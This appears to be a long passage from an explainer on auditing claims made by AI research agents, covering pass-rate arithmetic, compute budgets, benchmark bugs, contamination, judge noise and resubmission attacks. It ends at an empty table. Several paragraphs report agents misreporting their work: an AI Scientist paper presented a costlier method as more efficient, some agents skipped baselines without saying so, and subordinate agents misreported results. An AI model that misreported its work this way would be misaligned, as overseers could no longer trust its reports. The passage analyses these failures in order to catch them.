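Missed errors are harder to measure than false alarms, because someone has to know which errors were there to find. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used complaints from real users as the answer key. People who can't get a program to work often open a public "issue" on GitHub, a site where researchers publish code. *ReproRepo* collected such issues for 1,149 papers and tested whether agents could find the same obstacles, using snapshots of the code chosen to avoid revealing the answers.

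According to a secondary account, oracore.dev's *ReproRepo scales reproducibility audits with GitHub issues*, agents found a related problem for roughly 90% of the obstacles that stop people from reproducing a paper, but were weak at identifying the exact location. Even if that figure is right, it may not hold for problems like an under-tuned baseline, which runs without trouble, so users would seldom complain about it.

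Researchers can also plant errors and count how many an agent finds. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) does this with errors written by a language model. In a manually checked sample, 82.5% of the errors were valid. The paper warns that such errors may be easy for language models to detect, in which case the test would overstate how many important errors an agent finds. The test also can't measure false alarms directly, because a complaint about an unaltered passage may identify a mistake that was already there.

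### How much a pass is worth

Even an accurate auditor can pass many illusory gains if most of the claims it receives are illusory. Suppose agents submit 1,000 claims, of which 200 are real gains, and an auditor passes 90% of the real gains and 10% of the illusory ones. It then passes 180 real gains and 80 illusory ones, so only 69% of the 260 claims it passes are real.

In general, if p is the share of submitted claims that are real, s the share of real gains that pass, and f the share of illusory gains that pass,

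share of passes that are real = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

The result depends heavily on p, which agents can lower by submitting many weak ideas. The auditor is the same throughout the table, and only the number of real gains changes.

| Real gains among 1,000 claims | Real gains passed | Illusory gains passed | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
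| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |

These rates are invented for illustration, since nobody knows the true share of real gains among agents' claims. In this example, reducing false passes helps more than passing more of the real gains. With 200 real gains, an auditor that passed all of them instead of 90% would raise the share of passed claims that are real only from 69% to 71%. Halving the false-pass rate from 10% to 5% would raise it to 82%.

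The same auditor's rejections are much more reliable than its passes. Of the 740 claims it rejects, 720 (97%) are illusory. The other 20 are a tenth of all the real gains, and rejecting them could be a serious loss if one was important. A laboratory might therefore accept the rejection of a minor claim but order a second audit before discarding a promising claim or building on one that passed.

Allowing the auditor to answer "undecided" can also help. If it gave this answer for half of the claims it would otherwise misjudge, and for no others, 40 fewer illusory gains would pass and the share of passes that are real would again be 82%. In practice, it would also withhold some correct verdicts. Allowing "undecided" is often still worthwhile, but the ICML challenge's scoring discouraged its use.

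### Why reproduction rates don't settle the question

This calculation leaves out the results of the ICML challenge because they measure a different skill, reproducing papers. An agent that faithfully reproduces a paper also reproduces any under-tuned baseline in it. The challenge's instructions set no tuning budget for baselines, and according to Huxiu, the SAI audit compared each run's results with those in the paper.

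ABE-Ralph's check on the final numbers can miss a large change in the gain. It passes a reproduction if methods A and B finish in the same order as in the paper and A's score is close enough to the published one. In the invented claim about a new loss for image search, the new loss (A) scores 68.0 and the triplet loss (B) scores 66.0. A plain rerun would pass. If the agent also tuned the triplet loss and raised its score to 67.7, the rerun would still pass, because the new loss is ahead and its own score hasn't changed, even though the gain has shrunk from 2.0 points to 0.3.

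Some indirect evidence suggests that agents could do the missing work. GPT-5 often beat the published figures in the benchmark by Moukpe and colleagues, and an auditor needs much the same ability to improve baseline B's score. But those agents had one number to improve, while an auditor has to put equal effort into two methods and stop when the budget runs out, even if the result looks wrong. Agents that skip baselines or shorten training without reporting it, as several did in the reproductions by Yu and colleagues, would often fail to do this.

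A direct test would give an auditing agent claims already known to be true or false, then count how often it accepts false ones and rejects true ones. Published reality-check studies supply some such claims, but models may have read their conclusions in training, so new cases are safer. Researchers could create an illusory gain by adding an ineffective component to a method and tuning the altered version much more than the original. They could create a real gain by removing a clearly important component from a method, tuning both versions equally, and presenting the complete method as the new idea.

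The test would have to be fairly large. If an auditor passed 10 of 100 planted illusory gains, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of passing such gains would run from about 5.5% to 17.4%. Suppose it then audited 1,000 claims, of which 200 were real gains, and passed 90% of the real ones. Between 56% and 80% of the claims it passed could be real. With 1,000 planted cases and the same 10% rate, that range would narrow to between 65% and 73%. Each case needs its own full set of training runs, so researchers would probably have to use small models, and would then know the error rates only for audits at that scale.

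## What an audit costs in compute

Planted test cases are expensive for the same reason that audits are, because each verdict depends on many training runs. An auditor can estimate the cost before it starts:

GPU-hours = methods × datasets × (tuning trials + repeat runs) × GPU-hours per run

A GPU-hour is one hour of work on one graphics processor (GPU). The auditing agent's use of a language model is an additional expense, usually billed in dollars.

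Suppose the auditor compares method A with baseline B and three other baselines on 3 datasets. For each method on each dataset, it tries 25 settings and then trains 5 more times with the best one. If each run takes 2 GPU-hours, the audit needs 5 × 3 × (25 + 5) = 450 runs, or 900 GPU-hours. That would take just under five days on eight GPUs.

Doubling the number of methods or datasets doubles the compute required. Doubling the repeat runs from 5 to 10 adds only a sixth, so cutting repeats is a poor way to save compute, especially when the difference between A and B is small.

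The formula gives a minimum because it leaves out crashes, installation tests and the extra trials needed when a search range turns out to be too narrow. It also includes only one search per method, and one method can beat another just because its search was luckier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore repeated their entire study three times with new settings, data splits and random starts. In the example, three searches per method would take 2,250 GPU-hours, not counting the separate repeat runs.

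The auditing agent's use of a language model is probably a small part of the total cost. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes an agent that looks for faster ways to run the training of large language models. At list prices, that agent's language-model use cost about $58 per search on one model and $112 on another. If an auditing agent's use also cost $112, it would exceed the cost of 900 GPU-hours only at a price below about 12 cents per GPU-hour, which is implausibly low for a modern GPU.

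### What reality-check studies spent

Published reality checks have been much larger than this example, because most of them re-test a whole subfield at once. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) compared methods that learn without labels to describe images by separate properties, such as shape and colour. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared optimizers on small neural networks. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared optimizers on language models of up to 720 million parameters.

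| Study | What it compared | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues | 6 methods on 7 datasets | Over 12,000 |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 9 algorithms on 7 datasets | 45,900 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 15 optimizers on 8 problems | 53,760 |
| Semenov and colleagues | 11 optimizers on several language models | 2,900 |

Locatello and colleagues report that their study used 2.52 GPU-years on the P100, a GPU from 2016. That is about 22,000 GPU-hours, or 1.75 per model. They trained each of six settings from 50 random starts to measure the effect of chance, which turned out to matter more than the choice of method. Repeating only the best setting 50 times, as an audit of a single claim would, takes 2,352 models instead of 12,600. A later version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covers eight datasets and needed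 2.92 GPU-years, close to the 2.88 predicted by scaling the first total from seven datasets to eight.

Run times can vary widely within one study. Schmidt and colleagues report that one optimizer, Adam, takes from under a minute to five and a half hours on a K80, a GPU from 2014, depending on the problem. If every optimizer took as long as Adam, the whole study would have used roughly 97,000 GPU-hours, and three of the eight problems would account for 90% of that. An auditor could save a lot of compute by dropping the slow problems, but those may be the ones that most resemble the uses people care about.

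The language models took far longer to train. Semenov and colleagues used roughly 30,000 GPU-hours to train 2,900 models, or about ten per model, and still considered that a full search over every setting would take too much compute.

### What the claim itself cost

An agent can produce a claim using much less compute than an audit of it requires. Agents took 1,943 hours to generate the 135 papers in the study by Lee and colleagues, an average of 14.4 hours each. For six of the fifteen research directions, the agents had a machine with eight H200 GPUs. A session of average length on that machine would reserve 115 GPU-hours, about an eighth of the 900 in the example.

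The audit's compute use looks less excessive when compared with that of an ordinary research project. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a way of adapting language models to new tasks, reports runs of 2 to 6 hours and a total of roughly 2,500 GPU-hours for its original experiments, including tuning and unreported attempts. An audit with 450 runs of that length would use 900 to 2,700 GPU-hours, at most slightly more than the original research.

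Contestants in the ICML 2026 challenge worked on a far smaller scale. Hugging Face offered $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 applicants, which would pay for 900 GPU-hours only if each hour cost about 2 cents. The average contestant published between five and six logbooks, and so had less than $4 for each if they relied on the credit alone. That might pay for a small rerun of released code, but probably not for retuning several baselines.

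Most of the cost of auditing a claim about search with a language model comes from using the model rather than from training. Gideoni and colleagues budgeted $20 per mathematical problem for each of their two simple methods and for the ShinkaEvolve pipeline, and running all three cost over $70 per problem. The simple methods took one to three hours because independent samples can run in parallel, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. If a comparison gives both sides the same budget, even a trivial baseline costs as much as the claimant's search, although it may finish sooner.

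### Reusing and shortening runs

An auditor checking many claims in the same area can reuse its baseline runs. In the example, the four baselines take 720 of the 900 GPU-hours, and A takes the other 180. If ten claims concern the same datasets, the auditor can tune the baselines once and use 180 + 720/10 = 252 GPU-hours per claim. Schmidt and colleagues released all their runs partly for this purpose, and Locatello and colleagues released more than 10,000 trained models.

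An auditor can reuse baseline scores only while the protocol stays the same. If a new claim concerns longer training or a different model size, the old scores no longer give a fair comparison. To check a claim about speed, the auditor has to run new timings on its own machine. It also has to rerun the baselines whenever it replaces its hidden data.

Shorter tuning runs save about as much compute. Semenov and colleagues tuned their smallest language models on 2.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and kept the same settings for most of the longer runs. They retuned the methods for the longest runs, which used eight times as much text. If each of the 25 tuning runs in the example were an eighth of the full length, the audit would take about 244 GPU-hours instead of 900.

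The best settings for a short run may not suit a long one. When Semenov and colleagues retuned, they found that a widely used AdamW setting gave worse results than another value. An auditor that tunes only on short runs could therefore handicap whichever method needs the largest adjustment. The auditor can test for this by retuning A and its closest rival at full length on one dataset, which adds 100 GPU-hours in the example.

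### Auditing in stages

Staged auditing saves compute mostly on claims that fail early. Suppose the trivial baselines take 5 GPU-hours and 60% of claims beat them. For those claims, the auditor retunes B on one dataset, which takes 60 GPU-hours, and runs A five times at the agent's own settings, which takes 10. Half of those claims survive, so 30% of all claims go on to the remaining 830 GPU-hours of the full audit.

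| Stage | GPU-hours for a claim that reaches it | Share of claims that reach it | Average per submitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial baselines | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| One retuned baseline | 70 | 60% | 42 |
| All remaining runs | 830 | 30% | 249 |
| Total | 905 | | 296 |

The shares are invented, but staging would save compute with almost any others. If every claim reached the last stage, staging would use 905 GPU-hours instead of 900. The last stage accounts for 84% of the average, so stopping bad claims before it matters more than reducing the compute used by the first two. If a better second stage let only 20% of claims through, the average would fall to 213 GPU-hours.

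Stopping early also makes the audit more likely to reject a real gain, because A has to pass several tests instead of one. If each of three stages wrongly stopped 5% of the real gains that reached it, only 86% would pass all three. A may also fail the second stage because the agent's settings don't suit the common protocol. The auditor could therefore allow an appeal by retuning A on that one dataset before making the rejection final, which takes another 50 GPU-hours. Even if every early rejection were appealed, the average would rise only from 296 to 331 GPU-hours, plus the later stages for any appeal that succeeded.

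### Auditing a random sample

Auditing everything would take too much compute, even with staging. If each of the 5,730 machine-learning papers listed on arXiv in September 2026 contained one claim like the example, full audits would take about 5.2 million GPU-hours. That would keep about 7,200 GPUs busy for a month, and staged audits would still need about 2,400.

An auditor could instead draw 50 claims at random. With staged audits, these would take about 14,800 GPU-hours, or 21 GPUs for a month. If 20 of the 50 fail, the estimated failure rate is 40%, with a 95% margin of

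1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many audits.

The failure rate differs slightly from the share of illusory gains because the auditor makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 90% of real gains and 10% of illusory ones, as in the earlier illustration. A failure rate of 40% then implies that 37.5% of the claims are illusory. Undecided verdicts add uncertainty. If 10 of the 30 claims that didn't fail were undecided, the true failure rate in the sample could be from 40% to 60%.

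Readers can use a sample of audited claims to estimate how far to trust a stream of claims, such as all the claims from one research agent. A laboratory could use that estimate to decide whether a new version of its agent has become more reliable, whether the agent needs closer supervision, and how much weight to give a pass.

But readers learn very little from a sample audit about any single claim outside the sample. They know that roughly two in five of the unaudited claims would fail, but not whether the one they want to use would. Sampling therefore suits decisions about agents and policies, but anyone about to rely on a particular claim needs an audit of that claim.

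The sample has to be random, and the auditor should draw it only after the claimants have finalized their claims. Otherwise the claimants could take more care with the claims they expect the auditor to check. If the auditor skips claims that take a lot of compute to check, the failure rate applies only to the remaining claims.

### Whether checking should need no rerun

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, set a standard that every comparison check would fail. They call a research agent auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than the agent spent producing them. Reviewers may use the agent's outputs, its cited sources and a provenance graph, which links each claim through the agent's reasoning steps to the evidence. An agent doesn't meet the standard if reviewers have to rerun experiments or piece together its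 reasoning from logs.

The main example is a paper by the AI Scientist, a research agent from 2024. The agent was trying to reduce the computation needed for training without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate but used 23% more computation and took 18% more time, and the agent still presented it as an improvement in efficiency. Evaluators spent hours tracing the mistake through code and logs. They would have found it quickly if the claim had been linked directly to the measured computation.

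The argument for the standard is that checking can't keep up with claims that take little work to produce unless checking takes even less. Reading can meet that requirement. Lee and colleagues evaluated the papers in 63 hours, about 3% of the 1,943 hours it took to generate them, and exposed many false records.

However, an auditor can't learn the result of a run that nobody has done by reading records. For the invented claim about image search, a good provenance graph would show within minutes that the agent had hardly tuned the triplet loss, but not that most of the gain would vanish with equal tuning. It also wouldn't show how a trivial baseline performs or whether A still wins on other data, unless the agent had tested these itself.

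A fair comparison can't use much less compute than the work it checks, because the auditor has to give each baseline the same tuning budget as A. If the agent used 50 GPU-hours to tune A on a dataset, the auditor has to use 50 to tune each baseline on that dataset. The auditor can cap the budget for every method, but then it tests A at a smaller budget than the agent used.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count human time or compute as effort. Rasheed and colleagues measure audit effort as the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. An automated audit could use 900 GPU-hours but only a few minutes of a person's time to approve the list of baselines. It would do well on that measure but still fail their definition, which rules out all reruns.

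One compromise is for the claimant to do most of the runs. The auditor approves the baselines and the common protocol in advance, the claimant tunes every method and keeps the logs, and the auditor reruns a random selection. In the example, rerunning 30 of the 450 runs takes 60 GPU-hours. If the claimant had falsified a tenth of the runs, the selection would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would still have to inspect the baseline code and use its own data for the wider tests.

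The standard of Rasheed and colleagues is therefore good for record checks, and an auditor could reasonably refuse to start a comparison check until a claim meets it. But if the standard limited all checking, auditors would miss the gains that reality-check studies were designed to catch.

### Very large training runs

None of these savings is enough when a single run is very large. Suppose a laboratory claims that a new training method improves a language model that takes 500,000 GPU-hours to train. A full audit with 450 such runs would take 225 million GPU-hours. Even running A and B once each would take a million, with no tuning and no measure of chance variation.

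The compute required becomes prohibitive well below that size. Schmidt and colleagues considered it impossible to repeat their kind of study on larger models, even with significant hardware. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) reports 39,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours for its language-model experiments, including an allowance for failed runs. To save compute, it tuned the learning rate and batch size on small models and used scaling rules to set them for the larger ones. An auditor could do the same, but the verdict would then depend on the rules working equally well for A and B.

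Some claims about large training runs take little compute to check. *ATTUNE*'s agent tries to increase the number of tokens each GPU processes per second, which a short launch can measure without finishing the training. In one set of its searches, a measuring run took a little over 2 GPU-hours on average. An auditor could repeat the launch with both the old and the new configuration, but would also have to check, as *ATTUNE* does, that the faster version still computes the right thing.

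The quality of the finished model is much harder to check in a short run. When Semenov and colleagues trained small language models, many optimizers beat AdamW after one or two billion tokens, but AdamW narrowed the gap with two of them as training continued. An auditor that compared two optimizers only early in training could therefore certify a lead that would later shrink.

The remaining option is to compare A and B at several smaller sizes and see whether the gain holds as the models grow. Wen and colleagues did this with optimizers and found that the speedups shrank. Such an audit should return "inconclusive" for the full size, even if the trend looks stable, because nobody has run the baseline, B, at that size. Only a full-size run of B would settle the matter, and the laboratory has little reason to do one once its new model works.

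Laboratories have a reason to run the smaller audits. *ATTUNE* calculates how long a faster training recipe takes to save the compute used to find it, and the same arithmetic applies to audits. A real gain of 10% in training speed saves 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, of the GPU time. On 1,000 GPUs, that is about 2,200 GPU-hours a day. If only one audited claim in five is real, the laboratory uses 4,500 GPU-hours on full audits for each real gain it finds, and the gain saves that much in about two days of training. If the gain shrinks to 1% at full size, saving that much takes 19 days.

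## Illusory gains that would still pass

An auditor that could complete every run and made no mistakes would still pass some illusory gains. The test may be faulty for every method, or the gain may be real but have a different cause from the one the claimant gives. The claimant may have tried the audit many times. The gain may exist only at the size the auditor tested, or the comparison may omit a stronger method. The results may also be sound but answer a question that isn't worth asking.

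### Benchmark bugs

The common protocol gives A and B the same test, so any bug in the test affects both. But if one method triggers the bug more often, its effects don't cancel out in the comparison.

*Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such bugs in simulated robot tests. The team studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and methods that speed up these models by approximating their calculations. An approximation adds no ability, so it should not succeed more often than the original model, the baseline, but on some tasks it did. The team examined those tasks, then looked for similar faults in seven benchmarks. They found 22 bugs and four design limitations, where the software works as written but measures the task poorly. The table gives success rates in percent before and after they corrected three of the faults.

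| Task | Fault | Baseline | Accelerated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a shoe on a mat | The toe had to point left, which the instruction didn't mention | 65 → 74 | 68 → 69 |
| Pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin | Knocking the bottle off the table into the bin also counted | 24 → 24 | 28 → 22 |
| Place a fan on a pad | The simulated objects were far too light | 40 → 38 | 61 → 33 |

The largest increase in any success rate was on LIBERO-PRO, where bug fixes raised the baseline from 0.4% to 53.2% on one group of tasks. The baseline moved from joint last to first, but the three accelerated methods also rose to about 52%. The bugs had hidden nearly all the successes while hardly affecting the comparison. The fan task is more worrying for a claim that A beats B, because the baseline went from 21 points behind to 5 points ahead.

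The reversals on the shoe and bottle tasks are weaker evidence. If each rate came from 100 trials, chance alone would typically move the gap by about six points. The team also started from tasks where acceleration looked too good, so they may have been more likely to find faults that hurt the baseline.

A trivial baseline can expose some bugs. In one benchmark, the software sometimes chose the same counter as an object's starting point and its destination, so a robot that did nothing would have succeeded. Testing on more datasets helps if they use different scoring software, though all seven benchmarks had bugs of their own.

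The extra check is to compare a sample of scored trials with the instructions, especially trials where one method passed and the other failed. Chen and colleagues plotted each object's path against the region that counts as success. This was much quicker than recording video, which added 85% to the time per trial.

### Contamination

If a language model's training data included the test, the common protocol gives A and B the same contaminated model. The auditor then can't tell whether A made the model better at the task or better at recalling answers.

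*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

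| Model | Leaked items in HumanEval (programming) | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first to last, but it isn't necessarily the weakest model, because it could have solved some of the leaked items anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it leaked 80.1% of the items. Its scores imply that it solved about 92% of those and 86% of the rest. The leak may therefore have raised its GSM8K score by only a few points, unless ERNIE had also memorised items that it didn't recite.

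Rewording an old test doesn't remove the advantage of having seen its answers. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. Singh trained two copies of each model on the answers to different halves of the tasks, then compared the copies on the same tasks. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks, 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points on tasks with an equivalent but different data layout. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, and the size of the gains depends on this set-up, so they don't predict the effect on a real benchmark.

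Hidden tests can leak too. In one task, an agent has to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, and the hidden tests check four vocal ranges that the instructions never mention. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list the task's instructions, it included all four ranges. The paper also reports signs of similar recall in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, although a language model did the counting.

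The best extra check is a test written after the model's training data was collected. Dataset widening catches contamination if the added data are that new. The auditor can also let the model keep writing and check whether it recites test material, as these researchers did, but a model that recites nothing may still have benefited from a leak.

### A judge less precise than the gain

Some tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no answer key, so researchers often use a language model as a judge to score the replies. A common protocol uses the same judge for A and B, but that judge may score A higher for a style that other judges don't favor.

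Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, divides the error in a method's average score into four parts:

error variance = V₁/questions + V₂/judges + V₃/(questions × judges) + V₄/(questions × judges × repeats)

V₁ measures how much a method's relative performance varies between questions, and V₂ measures how much judges differ in how well they like the method. V₃ covers differences specific to one judge on one question, and V₄ covers chance variation when a judge rescores the same reply. The smallest difference between two methods that the benchmark can reliably detect is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

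Adding questions reduces every part of the error except V₂/judges. Even with unlimited questions, the smallest difference one judge could detect ranged from 0.40 to 1.09 points on a 0-to-5 scale across four sets of questions. Widening the dataset therefore does little to reduce this part of the error if the auditor keeps the same judge. Using four judges would halve those limits.

Many published gains are too small for their benchmarks to detect. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, the smallest detectable difference was 0.54 points with one judge and the usual 80 questions. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all smaller than that, with a median of 0.17 points.

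Those gains could still be real, and the limit of 0.54 is probably too high. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, and they used a general scoring guide. With MT-Bench's own guide, the number of judges needed for a standard level of reliability fell from 18 to 3.

A better method is to ask the judge which of two replies is better. Judges agreed far more on this question, and one was usually enough to rank the methods reliably. But a method won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, which is more than the median published gain in win rate of 7.0 points. The auditor should therefore run every comparison in both orders and require a gain larger than the smallest detectable difference. If the auditor still needs several judges, they should come from different developers. Models often make the same mistakes, though, so extra judges help less than the formula predicts.

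### Real gains with the wrong explanation

A claim often includes a reason, such as that method A beats method B because of its new loss function. The scores can pass all three steps even if the reason is wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), complain that researchers too often propose many changes together without testing them separately. Sometimes only one change produces the gain, and gains often come from tuning or data preparation.

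An ablation removes a change to test whether the gain depends on it, but the result can mislead when changes overlap. Suppose method A adds two changes to baseline B. Either change alone raises the score from 80 to 82, and both together also give 82. Removing either one leaves the score at 82, so neither seems to matter. The auditor should also add each change to B separately. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten changes have 1,024 combinations.

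Even a correct ablation doesn't show why a change works. For instance, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards instead of correct ones is a kind of ablation, and it still produced most of the gain in mathematics. That left two explanations. The model might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helps it, or training might help it recall problems it had already seen.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran tests for which the two explanations predict different results. They first gave the model the opening 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed none on a benchmark released later. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards improved its performance and random rewards gave no reliable gain.

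This is strong evidence of memorisation, although long arithmetic also differs from the problems in MATH-500 in other ways. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the gain had a simpler cause, the prompt format. The untrained model did badly with the official chat format, and training mostly brought its score back to the level it reached without that format. An auditor could have found this by testing the untrained model with and without the chat format.

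The extra check is therefore a test for which the competing explanations predict different results. No general procedure produces such a test, because somebody has to think of the other explanation first. If nobody has, the auditor can certify that A scores higher than B and leave the reason out of the verdict.

### Trying the audit many times

Suppose an auditor wrongly passes 5% of worthless claims. If a claimant submits 50 worthless claims and the auditor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The claimant can then publish only the claims that passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, raise the same problem with using peer review to test research agents, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

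New test data for each submission doesn't solve this, because every worthless claim still has a 5% chance of passing. The auditor has to count the submissions and demand stronger evidence from each one. If the auditor passes only 0.1% of worthless claims, the chance of at least one false pass in 50 submissions is at most 5%. But more real gains will fail. With a standard one-sided test, a gain that passed 80% of the time at the 5% threshold would pass only 27% of the time at the 0.1% threshold. Restoring the 80% would need about 2.5 times as much test data.

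Resubmission is more dangerous if the auditor reuses its hidden data and reveals exact scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no model. A claimant could submit random labels for 4,000 hidden emails 1,000 times, keep the submissions that score above 50%, and label each email by a majority vote among them. The final labels would be right on about 61% of the hidden emails, but on only 50% of any others.

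The remedy is to reveal less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a procedure called Thresholdout:

1. The auditor scores a submission on the training data and on the hidden data.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which the claimant already knows.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
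4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In an experiment testing Thresholdout, the data were random numbers and the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A classifier built on 500 of 10,000 features, selected because they seemed related to the labels in both the training and the hidden data, still scored over 63% on the hidden data. With Thresholdout, the false improvement disappeared, although the experiment used looser settings than the method's proof requires.

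Thresholdout's main limit is its budget. The auditor can answer a huge number of submissions that score about the same on the training data and the hidden data, but each one that fits only the training data may use up part of the budget. Once the budget is gone, the auditor needs new hidden data.

The same reasoning also supports a simpler rule, in which the auditor returns only "pass" or "fail" and accepts no more submissions after the first pass. Until then, the claimant sees only failures, so it could have planned all its submissions in advance. Reusing the hidden data therefore gives it no extra advantage, and the 5% limit for 50 submissions still holds. A third verdict, such as "inconclusive", would reveal slightly more.

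Blum and Hardt designed their method, the Ladder, for competitions with a public leaderboard. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so participants learn almost nothing from small lucky differences. For k submissions and n test items, the worst-case error grows as (log k / n)^(1/3), while an ordinary leaderboard's can grow as √(k/n). In a simulated attack, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth. On 1,785 real submissions to a photograph-rating competition, it left the rankings almost unchanged, so it would probably do honest participants little harm.

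The mathematical guarantee is too loose to verify small gains. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 test items, the formula gives an error of about nine points, ignoring constant factors, so it can't rule out that a two-point gain is illusory.

The usual version also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An organisation that can start a new agent for every submission can easily get around a per-agent limit, so the auditor should count submissions by organisation.

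These remedies protect only against luck. If a claimant finds a bug in the scoring program, its claims can pass every time. More generally, a claimant that knows how an audit works can shape its claims to pass, so the auditor should keep some tests unannounced.

### Gains that change with size

A gain can be real on small models within an auditor's budget but absent on the larger models people use, as with the optimizer speedups that shrank as models grew. A method may also help only large models, in which case an audit on small ones would reject it.

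Testing several model sizes helps less than it may seem. Suppose an auditor measures A's gain at 0.1, 0.32 and 1 billion parameters, each with a margin of error of 0.5 points, then fits a straight line to the gains against the logarithm of model size and extends it to 100 billion. Even if the true trend is straight, the margin of error at 100 billion is about 1.8 points, which could hide the loss of most of a two-point gain. If the trend bends, that margin is unreliable, so only a comparison at full size can settle whether the gain persists.

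### Rivals the auditor doesn't know

An audit can show that A beats the methods the auditor thought to run, but a stronger method may exist in another field, under another name, or in a paper nobody connected with the task.

In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent built its paper around a method for steering a language model's personality traits. It then tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. If the agent had skipped that test and the auditor had not known of the rival method, the claim could have passed all three steps.

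If a comparison leaves out a rival method, a trivial baseline catches the problem only if that method is simple. Testing on more datasets doesn't help, because the rival is missing from those comparisons too. The auditor can ask specialists in neighbouring fields to suggest rivals, or publish the claim and the protocol and invite suggestions before it issues a verdict. If it keeps its earlier results, it only has to run the newly suggested method.

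No check can prove that a better method doesn't exist. The verdict should therefore include a date and a list of the methods that A beat.

### Sound numbers, poor question

A gain on a poor question isn't strictly illusory, but it can mislead anyone who takes a pass as a sign of progress. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when TabPFN, a model for data tables, receives data unlike its usual inputs.

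The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of language-model use for each question. They did the engineering without human help, except with one fault in their software. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
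| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents seem to have reported their final numbers honestly. Kirgis and colleagues went through the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to tell a better story. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

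The reviewers objected to what the agents had chosen to study and what they concluded. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had picked the main personality traits by hand. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, said the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and then made "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal could work. He also thought the paper added little to earlier research.

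An auditor could catch part of this by refusing to certify Nguyen's broader "no signal can work" when the agent had tested only a few signals. The auditor could also draw new traits at random, as in dataset widening, to see whether the results depended on the agent's choice of traits. But Africa also found it unclear why the paper's way of describing traits mattered, and an auditor can't resolve that by training models.

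No automated check is known to catch illusory gains reliably. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms, and the built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether that reviewer would have accepted a good one. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts.

The best available check is the judgement of people who know the question well, but it is far from perfect. These reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two questions are also too few to show much about how often agents choose badly, although a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the TabPFN question had many of the same problems.

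### What each step catches

"Partly" means that the step catches some cases of the fault.

| Fault | Common protocol | Trivial baselines | Dataset widening | Extra check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
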